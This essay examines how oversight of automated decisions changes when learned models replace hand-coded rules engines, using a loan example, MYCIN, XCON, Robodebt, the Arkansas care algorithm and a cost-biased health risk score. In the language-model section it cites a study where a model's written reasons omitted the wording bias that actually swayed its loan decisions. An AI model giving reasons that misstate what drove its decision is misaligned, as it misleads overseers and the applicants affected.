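# What Oversight Loses When Learned Models Replace Hand-Coded Rules Engines

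## How rules engines and learned models reach a decision

A rules engine is software that applies if-then rules, written by people, to the facts of a case. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies have used rules engines for decades, for jobs like approving loans and checking prescriptions. Learned models now make many of the decisions that rules engines used to make. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, produces a learned model's logic by adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs agree with a record of past cases. Some organisations have gone further and use large language models, which are neural networks, trained on text, that can apply a policy written in ordinary language.

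Managers, auditors, regulators, and sometimes judges have to answer for these systems or check them, even though they did not build them. How well they can do this depends a good deal on whether the system is legible, meaning that a competent person can read its full decision logic and follow it by hand.

A small loan application is enough to show what changes. Suppose that someone asks a bank for a personal loan, and that the bank looks at four facts:

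- The applicant's credit history is two years long.
- The applicant's cards are at 85% of their limits (lenders call this utilisation).
- The applicant fell behind on one payment in the past year (a delinquency).
- Six lenders asked to see the applicant's credit file in the past six months (inquiries).

All four count against the applicant. High utilisation may reflect a loss of income or trouble managing debt, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), and a burst of inquiries may mean that a borrower is becoming overextended. Each of the four systems below refuses the loan, but they differ in how they reach that decision and in what someone checking it could find out.

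### Written rules

The bank's rules engine might hold four rules:

1. If the history is under three years and utilisation is above 80%, the file is strained.
2. If the file is strained and there is a delinquency in the past year, refuse.
3. If there were more than four inquiries in the past six months, refer the case to a loan officer.
4. If no other rule settles the case, approve.

These rules form the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them and contains nothing about lending. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on a medical advice program that a Stanford team began in the early 1970s, describes two ways an engine can work. In forward chaining, it starts from the data. The two-year history and the 85% utilisation satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds "the file is strained" to its facts. Rule 2 then applies, and the answer is a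 refusal. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a goal, which here is to determine whether to refuse. Rule 2 can establish a refusal only if the file is strained, so the engine goes back to rule 1, which needs the history and the utilisation. The engine then requests those two facts. MYCIN mostly worked backward, which suited a program that had to get its information from a busy physician, since it requested each piece when a rule needed it.

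There is a snag in the bank's rules. The applicant also satisfies rule 3, so one rule says refuse and another says refer. A decision table brings this kind of clash into the open. It gives each input and output a column and each rule a row:

| Row | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies, past year | Inquiries, past 6 months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 3 years | above 80% | 1 or more | any | refuse |
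| B | any | any | any | more than 4 | refer |
| C | any | any | any | any | approve |

The applicant matches all three rows. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) explains that a table therefore has a hit policy, which determines what happens when several rows match. Under a "first hit" policy, the first matching row applies, so the bank refuses the applicant under row A. Under a "unique hit" policy, no case may match more than one row, so this table would be faulty. Deleting row C would create a different fault, because someone with a clean ten-year record and one inquiry would match no row. Calvanese and colleagues wrote algorithms that find both kinds of fault automatically.

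The bank's credit policy staff put this system's logic in the table, where an overseer can read it. The overseer can also read a log of what happened to one applicant. MYCIN kept this kind of log, storing which rules it had tried for each goal, whether each succeeded and, if one failed, why. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, points out that an explanation could then consist of printing the rules. For the loan, it would be a single line, "refused under row A". A three-row table easily meets the primary goal of *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), a notation for decision tables published by the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, which is to be "readily understandable by all business users".

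### Points and factors fitted to data

A scorecard looks much like a decision table, but people did not choose its numbers. It divides each characteristic into ranges and gives each range a number of points; the score is the sum. With made-up points, the bank's scorecard could be:

| Characteristic | Range and points |
|---|---|
| Length of history | under 3 years: 10; 3 to 10 years: 25; over 10 years: 40 |
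| Utilisation | above 80%: 5; 50% to 80%: 20; below 50%: 40 |
| Delinquencies, past year | one or more: 0; none: 45 |
| Inquiries, past 6 months | more than 4: 5; 4 or fewer: 25 |

The applicant gets 10 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 20 points. If the bank approves at 90, it refuses the loan. Someone with a fifteen-year history, the same 85% utilisation, no delinquencies and one inquiry gets 40 + 5 + 45 + 25 = 115 points and the loan. Strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Row A of the decision table does not allow this. An applicant who fails its test is refused, whatever the rest of the file looks like.

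The points come from past loans. An analyst collects a sample of accounts with known outcomes (the Federal Reserve Board mentions a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 defaults), divides each characteristic into ranges and runs a logistic regression. The log-odds of default is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are one to four when the chance of default is 20%. Logistic regression treats the log-odds as a sum of one contribution per characteristic and finds the contributions that best fit the sample. The analyst then rescales them into convenient points. Because credit characteristics convey much of the same information, a typical model needs only eight to fifteen.

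So a scorecard is a learned model, but anyone can read its table in full and recompute a score by hand. The table doesn't show why going above 80% utilisation lowers the score by 15 points rather than 30. The reason lies in the sample and the regression, and an overseer who wants it has to ask for both.

Insurers have an equivalent in their premium tables, which mostly come from generalized linear models. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, call these models near-ubiquitous in the field. The analyst picks the predictors, such as driver age and vehicle type, and software estimates a coefficient β for each. If the model works with the logarithm of the expected cost μ, then

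$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p \quad\text{and so}\quad \mu = e^{\beta_0} \times e^{\beta_1 x_1} \times \dots \times e^{\beta_p x_p}.$$

Exponentiating turns the sum of terms into a product of factors. For example, a coefficient of 0.40 for young drivers becomes a factor of about 1.49, which raises a base premium of 400 to 597. Multiplying factors from a table, which a clerk can do, is the most common way to price insurance.

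Models fitted to data therefore vary in how legible they are. Scorecards and regression tables are almost as easy to read as written rules, while other fitted models are opaque. Even models fitted by the same method can differ. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, used boosting, the technique behind the much less readable models described next, to produce short point tables meant for people to add up. Hall, Cox and colleagues, in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021), write that business and legal staff could read some models designed to be interpretable directly, while others make sense only to advanced technical practitioners.

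The simplicity that makes scorecards easy to read also makes them somewhat inflexible. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that utilisation of 85% gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. A lender may suspect that heavy card use is a worse sign in the shorter file. One remedy is to sort applicants into groups and fit a separate scorecard for each, but someone has to come up with the groups. The classic version of the FICO score, the most widely used US credit score, had ten scorecards in 2007.

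### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees find such combinations without anyone suggesting them. The model is a long list of small decision trees. Each tree asks a few questions about the applicant and ends in a leaf with a number on it, and the model adds up the numbers. For applicant *i* with features *x*, Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, a paper on a widely used program for fitting such models, write the prediction as

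$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i),$$

where each *f* is one tree. Three tiny trees will do for the loan. Their leaf values follow an example in which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, let a short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default only when they occur together. The starting value of −9 and the cut-offs are invented.

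- Tree 1: Is the history under three years? If no, add 0. If yes, is utilisation above 80%? If yes, add 4; if no, add 0.
- Tree 2: Is there a delinquency in the past year? If yes, add 3; if no, add 0.
- Tree 3: Were there more than four inquiries in the past six months? If yes, add 2.5; if no, add 0.

The applicant's total is −9 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of default. If the bank refuses anyone above −3, or about a 5% chance, it refuses this applicant. If the applicant pays the cards down to 30%, Tree 1 gives 0, the total drops to −3.5, and the bank approves. The same repayment changes nothing for someone with a fifteen-year history, because Tree 1 does not test utilisation for a history that long. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. On the scorecard, paying the cards down raised every applicant's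 score by 35 points.

The program builds the trees one at a time. At step *t* it looks for the tree that most improves the running total, by making this quantity small:

$$\sum_i l\big(y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{(t-1)} + f_t(x_i)\big) + \Omega(f_t).$$

Here *y* is each past borrower's actual outcome, *l* is a penalty for wrong predictions, and Ω is a complexity term that grows with the number of leaves and the size of their values. There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so the program starts from a single leaf, tries different splits on each feature, keeps the one that reduces the penalty most, and repeats the process on the new leaves. It would add the second question in Tree 1 because, among past borrowers with short histories, that question helped separate those who defaulted from those who repaid.

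A real model would be messier. The program usually scales down each new tree so that later trees have room to improve on it. An effect like the +4 would then build up in small parts over many trees, each with slightly different cut-offs. A model with 500 trees of sixteen leaves has 8,000 leaf values. The bank can open the file that holds them, and an overseer with a computer can retrace any single decision exactly, but nobody can take in the whole model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that one feature's contribution is hard to gauge when every tree may use several. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that a lender using hundreds of trees has no table of coefficients to give a regulator. People at the bank chose the features, the training sample and the settings, and an overseer can still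 ask about those choices.

### A language model with the policy in prose

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed curve or threshold to the sum, and sends the output to the next layer. In training, a program repeatedly measures the error on example cases and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Even in a small network for the loan, with four inputs, no single weight would represent the effect of utilisation, because the units mix the inputs from the first layer onward.

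Large language models are networks of this kind with billions of weights. Developers train them first to predict the next fragment of a text, and then to follow instructions. To answer a prompt, the network computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.

To use a language model for the loan, the bank writes its policy in ordinary sentences. For example, it might write that heavy card use is a concern when the credit history is short, and that recent missed payments weigh strongly against approval unless the applicant has a convincing explanation. The bank then adds the application and an instruction. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by language models, uses "Decide whether to APPROVE this loan application". The model produces a refusal and a paragraph of reasons.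 It can also accept a letter from the applicant about the hospital stay that caused the late payment, but the other three systems have no column for such a letter.

The logic is now split between the policy, which bank staff wrote and anyone can read, and the model's weights, which came out of training at another company. The weights determine what counts as a "convincing" explanation and how much difference "strongly" makes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies that a model picks up in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". An overseer can read the policy, the instruction and the written reasons, but has no assurance that the reasons match what drove the decision. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model refused a casually worded request for $73,937 for a holiday and approved the same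 request in formal wording. The reasons for the refusal described the holiday as a "significant red flag", while those for the approval described the overall risk as very low. Such reversals are not typical. In a related comparison of flawless with error-filled English, the average shift in favour of the flawless version was only 0.035. But the model's reasoning mentioned the quality of the language only about 1% of the time, so someone who read only the reasons would have missed the effect.

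A rules engine gives the same answer to the same facts every time, but a language model may give a different answer when a case is repeated. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found full consistency only in some smaller language models, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice from the output. One large model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed the paper's consistency requirement in every configuration.

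A bank can use a language model in a way that gives staff more to inspect. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks corporate loan applications against a real lending policy of 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs. The language model first turns the policy into a list of separate rules, which experts can read and correct. It then compares an application with each rule in turn and gives a verdict with evidence. In a trial on 11 applications, the prototype correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and found some that staff had overlooked. It missed one because the model failed to determine whether conditions listed at the end of an application belonged to the new loan or an old one. It also raised false alarms, but their number is unclear because Voboril reviewed only selected findings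 with an expert. Experts can read the rules in this design, but not how the network gets from a rule and an application to a verdict.

### Why organisations switch

Accuracy is the usual argument for learned models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, the family that includes boosted trees, gained three to five points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so the gain means three to five more correct rankings in every hundred such pairs. That could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but the logistic scorecard is still the standard in regulated retail lending. Hall and colleagues also report that some leading scholars think opaque models are probably no more accurate than well-built interpretable ones on tabular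 data, the kind lenders mostly use.

The case for learned models is stronger where the inputs are text or images. A corporate loan application contains an account manager's comments, a risk assessment and pages of accounts, and no one can list in advance every way a relevant remark might be worded. Rules also take work to write. MYCIN's rules came out of repeated meetings in which physicians said what they would do and a programmer showed them the consequences. A learned model needs a record of past outcomes instead, and a language model can start from the organisation's existing policy document. Running costs matter less to the choice, since applying a scorecard to a few million cases already costs about as little as applying it to a few hundred.

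### The tasks of oversight

Overseeing any of these systems involves six tasks, and the switch affects each of them differently.

- Stating the specification, which is the account of what the system should do and the standard for calling a decision right or wrong. The decision table comes close to being its own specification. For the boosted trees the bank has said little more than that predictions should match past repayment.
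- Verifying or testing the system against that specification. Verification proves that a property holds for every possible input in some range; testing runs a sample of cases. Anyone can verify from the decision table that the bank never refuses an applicant without a delinquency. With the language model the bank can only run cases and see.
- Explaining a single decision, above all to the person on the receiving end, as US law requires of lenders who refuse credit.
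- Reviewing the system from outside, in an audit by someone who did not build it and may have to argue for access.
- Catching failures in use, for instance when a data feed breaks or the people who apply no longer resemble those in the training sample.
- Correcting what has gone wrong. In the decision table this means editing a row. Boosted trees usually need refitting, which can move the scores of applicants who had nothing to do with the fault, though the bank can also place a hand-written rule around the model to block certain outputs. With the language model, staff can reword the policy, and then have to run cases again to find out whether the new wording made any difference.

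## How legible hand-coded systems were in practice

Working rules engines were much larger than the bank's three-row table, with hundreds or thousands of rules that many people wrote over several years. How much an overseer loses when a learned model replaces such an engine depends on how well people could read, check and repair it, and the record is mixed. MYCIN could print every step behind its advice, yet people who had not written its rules struggled to change them. In Australia, a formula simple enough to state in one sentence produced unlawful debts for more than four years.

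### What MYCIN could explain

A physician using MYCIN answered questions at a terminal about a patient with an infection. Instead of answering, they could type WHY or HOW.

Scott and colleagues reproduce one such session. The fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, rule 037, and separates the conditions it has already established from the one it still needs. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how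 strongly the conditions count for or against the conclusion.

When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints that it needs the family because rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction. For the point about oxygen, MYCIN prints the conclusions it drew from rule 027. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

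MYCIN logged each consultation as a tree of goals, so it could answer WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. It produced the English from templates. Rule writers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had a stock phrase with blanks for the program to fill in, so a new rule needed no separate description if it used existing functions. The explanations were faithful, meaning that they accurately reflected what the program had done, because MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran.

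The facility could also explain why MYCIN had not asked a question. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey shows a physician checking whether the program had considered steroids, which weaken the immune system. MYCIN had not asked about them because the physician had already said that the patient was not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). Two rules had turned that answer into a definite finding that the patient was not taking steroids. If the physician had overlooked a prescription, the trace would have shown which answer to correct.

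MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the project's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would be useful to physicians too. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. *Major Lessons from This Work* recounts that the team had meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and that it retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. So there is no record of whether physicians with real patients would have used the explanations to catch mistakes.

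### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of MYCIN's explanation facility when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which was nowhere in the program. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can tell when to break the rule, since treating a child's life-threatening infection may matter more than preventing stained teeth. Someone who knows only the rule can't make that judgment, because the rule doesn't show whether the harm it prevents is cosmetic or fatal.

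Other conditions were added for largely non-medical reasons. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to spare the user a silly question. The notation doesn't distinguish this condition from a clinical threshold, so an auditor could waste time looking for medical evidence for the age of 17.

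*Major Lessons from This Work* notes that MYCIN's rules expressed different kinds of knowledge in an identical form, including causes (streptomycin can cause deafness), definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) and correlations, some of which might hold only by chance at one hospital. A reviewer would want to know which rules are correlations from one hospital, because those may become wrong within a year and need rechecking much sooner than definitions.

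In practice, the rules depended on the people who had written them. Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that others found the rule set difficult to modify. Reorganising the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the original authors. Consulting them has limits too, because physicians often could not say why rules they believed and followed were correct.

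This is partly a problem of bad documentation. MYCIN's rules had a slot for a written justification, and Clancey compares a rule base to any other program, which needs extensive documentation and a well-structured design. Unlike a split in a boosted tree, a rule also has an author, who can often supply a missing reason. But the organisation has to record that reason while the author is still around, and a rules engine will run without it.

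### Thousands of rules at Digital

Unlike MYCIN, which was a research program, XCON was a commercial one, and it shows what happened to a rules engine under years of heavy use. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers as collections of parts, about 90 for a typical VAX-11. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. Digital started building XCON, first called R1, to do this in 1978 with a group at Carnegie Mellon University.

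Hand-coded rules improved on earlier methods. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that three previous attempts to configure computer orders automatically had failed, partly because ordinary programming made it hard to see how the pieces interacted and to add new knowledge. The rule-based prototype of 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, the system had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before.

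XCON also kept growing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They rated its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and blame it largely on rules whose functions and roles nobody had properly specified.

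Of the roughly 2,500 rules Digital added to the early system, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% to new types of computer and about 15% to new tasks such as laying out cables, and any system would have needed updating for those. They also considered maintenance expensive but well worth the money. Still, half of the 6,200 rules would have changed within a year of a reviewer reading them all.

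### Why readable rules do not make a readable system

Bobrow and colleagues give a typical XCON rule in rough English. It applies when, among other things, the program is putting modules into a box and has chosen which module to try. Its action is to "enter the context of verifying panel space for a multiplexer". An engineer can understand each phrase, but what happens next depends on every other rule that requires that context, and those rules may be anywhere in the list.

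The combined behaviour of hand-coded rules can be hard to follow because the rules do not call each other directly. Each one changes a shared store of facts, and other rules react to the change. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, illustrate this with a program that adds two single-digit numbers. In an ordinary programming language, it is a five-line loop. Written as rules, it needs odd conditions whose only purpose is to stop a step from running twice, and it would not add at all if the fifth rule came before the first. They conclude that rules generally make a system's overall behaviour less transparent than ordinary code does, even though each rule is easier to understand than a piece of code.

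The bank's small table already has a version of this. Read alone, Row C approves everybody, but under the "first hit" policy it carries the unwritten condition that neither of the rows above applies. A reader can supply that condition in a table of three rows, but couldn't realistically do so in one of three thousand.

Shared facts also cause trouble. In the bank's rules engine, rule 2 relies on the "strained" label that rule 1 assigns. Suppose the marketing department also uses the label to decide who gets a leaflet about budgeting, and has the utilisation threshold in rule 1 lowered from 80% to 60% so that more people receive one. The bank would now refuse an applicant with a two-year history, 70% utilisation, one missed payment and no inquiries, whom it would have approved before the change. A reviewer comparing the old and new text of rule 2 would find no difference. Software can check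 a rule set for contradictions and gaps, but the edited rules do not contradict each other.

How serious this is depends on the type of rule. Davis and King say that rule order is usually unimportant in systems that work backward from a goal, as MYCIN did, and that adding a rule to such a system is simple. Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish rules that hold with certainty from rules that express degrees of belief in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013, originally 1986). "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" stays true whatever other rules someone adds. Rules with certainty factors do not generally have this independence.

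Their example uses two urns. One holds one white ball and two black, and the other holds two white and one black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws two balls without putting the first one back. How strongly a black second ball suggests the mostly black urn depends on the first ball. If the first was also black, the urn must be the mostly black one, because the other has only one black ball. If the first was white, the second raises the chance of the mostly black urn only from one in three to one in two. No single number attached to the rule "if the second ball is black, suspect the mostly black urn" can be right in both cases, so a reviewer can't judge the number without also looking at the rules for the other evidence.

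Lending and benefit rules can have this problem too, even though most of them lack certainty factors. Unlike facts about parallel lines, they are instructions about what to do, with exceptions, defaults and priorities. Heckerman and Horvitz treat contradictory rules as a special case, but conflicts between rules are routine in a policy full of exceptions.

### Robodebt

Size was not the problem with Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The federal Department of Human Services developed it, and it ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looking for overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Its central step, income averaging, was simple enough to do on the back of an envelope. It took a person's income for the year from tax office data and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights:

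$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}.$$

Averaging was a problem because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In a simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Their annual income is $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight.

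| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | none claimed | $500 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit implied by averaging | none claimed | $75 |

The person reported everything honestly and received the right amount. On the averaged figures, they received $425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, which produces a debt of $5,525. The same formula gives the right answer for someone who really did earn $1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy academic who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings through the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students,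 because the academic year and the tax year do not match. People with irregular work are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that the government planned to apply Robodebt to more than 850,000 cases and recover over $1 billion. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could call witnesses, made 57 recommendations. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface, which is reproduced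 in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

People noticed the fault early. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the commission's findings by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight agencies held inquiries, and that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge government decisions, rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt and left the method in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

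### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In Arkansas, the difficulty was getting hold of the rules. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people could have under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Previously, the nurses who assessed them had used their own judgement. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), Colin Lecher's article for The Verge, describes how an assessor still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but a program then used about 60 of the answers to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

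The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, although Lecher found it hard to decipher without expert help. The people who lost hours did not have those pages, and few could have understood much of them. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and the lawsuit revealed two errors. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Someone had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. In another case, an assessor had recorded no foot problems, one of the algorithm's factors, for an amputee. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the system because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change.

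Readable rules protect people only if three conditions hold. A competent person must be able to work out what the rules do. Someone with the standing to challenge them, such as an affected person's lawyer, a tribunal or an auditor, must be able to get them. Someone with the power to change the system must then act. An expert could read the Arkansas rules, but the people affected needed a lawsuit before anyone on their side could check them. Robodebt's method was readable and known to its critics, but the government kept using it. Replacing either system with a learned model would have removed legibility, which was not the safeguard that failed in either case.

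### Does it help to know the exact line?

A defender of rules engines could reply that the faults in both systems at least had exact locations. The Robodebt error was a division by 26, and the Arkansas errors were a wrong version and a wrong code. Once the people in charge accepted that something was wrong, they knew what to change and could change it without affecting anything else.

This is a serious advantage, and it helped the government correct past debts as well as fix the system. Averaging had either contributed to a debt or it had not, so the government could identify the affected debts and, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records, reduce them all to zero. Critics could also state their objection in a sentence and demonstrate it with one person's payslips. Suppose the department had instead fitted gradient-boosted trees to past overpayment cases, and the model was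 too harsh on people with irregular work. Critics might have found the pattern by comparing thousands of outcomes, if they could get the data, but they would have had no specific rule to show a tribunal. The department could have answered that the model used many factors and was accurate on average.

The reply is weaker on two other points. Knowing exactly where a fault is helps only after someone has noticed it and decided to fix it. Hospitals have run rule-based alerts that stopped working long before anyone noticed. Robodebt's division by 26 was part of the scheme's intended design, not a programming slip. Much of the money its designers hoped to recover depended on averaging, so removing that line meant giving up the plan, and legible code doesn't make an organisation want to do that.

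The reply also assumes that a correction changes only what it was meant to change. That was roughly true of one formula in Australia. It was much less true at Digital, where, according to Bobrow and colleagues, staff sorted reported problems into categories, assigned each to a specific person, and sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because a fix interacted with earlier ones. The owners of a large rules engine can usually find the faulty rule, but they may still need to rerun many old orders to discover what else the repair changed, as the owner of a learned model also has to do.

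## Where the specification goes when behaviour is learned

Staff can read the same rules that a rules engine runs, so the rules are most of the specification. Anyone who thinks the bank in the loan example is too strict about card balances can point to the 80% in row A of its decision table, argue for 90%, and work out who would then get a loan. A single case in which the engine refuses an applicant whom the table approves proves that the engine has malfunctioned.

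Gradient-boosted trees have no line like that. The bank's staff still made choices about what they wanted, but those choices now sit in four places:

- The target variable is the outcome that the model learns to predict. The bank might choose "at least 90 days late within two years".
- The training data are the past cases that the model learns from. The bank knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, so the people it refused are missing.
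- The loss function is the formula that scores the model's predictions during fitting.
- The acceptance test is the result that the model must achieve before the bank uses it, such as an AUC of at least 0.75 on past loans that played no part in the fitting.

An overseer could read a description of all four in an afternoon, but none of them specifies what should happen to an applicant with a two-year credit history and cards at 85% of their limits.

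### What the loss function leaves open

A common loss for yes-or-no outcomes such as default is log loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

Here *n* is the number of past borrowers, *y* is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and *p* is the model's predicted chance that the borrower would default. If the model predicted a 10% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, for a borrower who repaid, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, for one who defaulted. Fitting makes the average penalty as small as it can.

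This formula omits much of what a lending policy would normally cover, including the cost of a mistake. If the bank earns $500 when a borrower repays and loses $9,500 when a borrower defaults, it breaks even at a 5% chance of default, which is about where the earlier example put the cut-off. Neither amount appears in the formula, so someone has to choose the cut-off separately. The formula also doesn't distinguish between good and bad grounds for a refusal, so a model that relies on postcodes gets the same loss as one that relies on missed payments if their predictions agree.

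The loss also does not depend on anyone outside the sample. The boosted trees gave the applicant a 62% chance of default. If no past borrower had the same combination of short credit history, full credit cards, missed payment and inquiries, a model that gave the applicant a 2% chance could have the same loss.

It is hard even to say what would count as an error. If the bank had made the loan and the applicant had repaid it, the estimated 62% chance of default could still have been right, because 38 out of every 100 such borrowers should repay. Since the standard consists of averages, an overseer can show that the model is wrong about a large group of people, but not from a single outcome.

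In one respect, though, the learned model is easier to challenge. The decision table does not state its purpose, just as MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children did not mention that the drug stains developing teeth. The learned model's target variable comes much closer to a statement of purpose, and a reader can dispute it.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial algorithm of this type. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

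This team had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, as well as the patients' medical records, whereas outside researchers often see only the outputs. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

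Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

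The fault lay in the model's target. The programme was for people who needed care, but the manufacturer had trained the model to predict how much patients would cost. Sicker people usually cost more because they use more care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, however, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill these patients were.

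An auditor who read every line of the model's code would probably have passed it. The model did not use race, and its cost predictions were about right for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average medical costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The code had no bug, and a fully legible model with the same target could have had the same fault. The description of the target as "total medical expenditure" was a much better clue, because it could lead an auditor to ask whether spending measures illness.

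The algorithm was known to predict cost, and many experts thought that a sensible target. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But knowing the target wasn't enough to see how far cost differed from need, which required diagnoses and laboratory results. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but an auditor can't answer it from the documentation alone.

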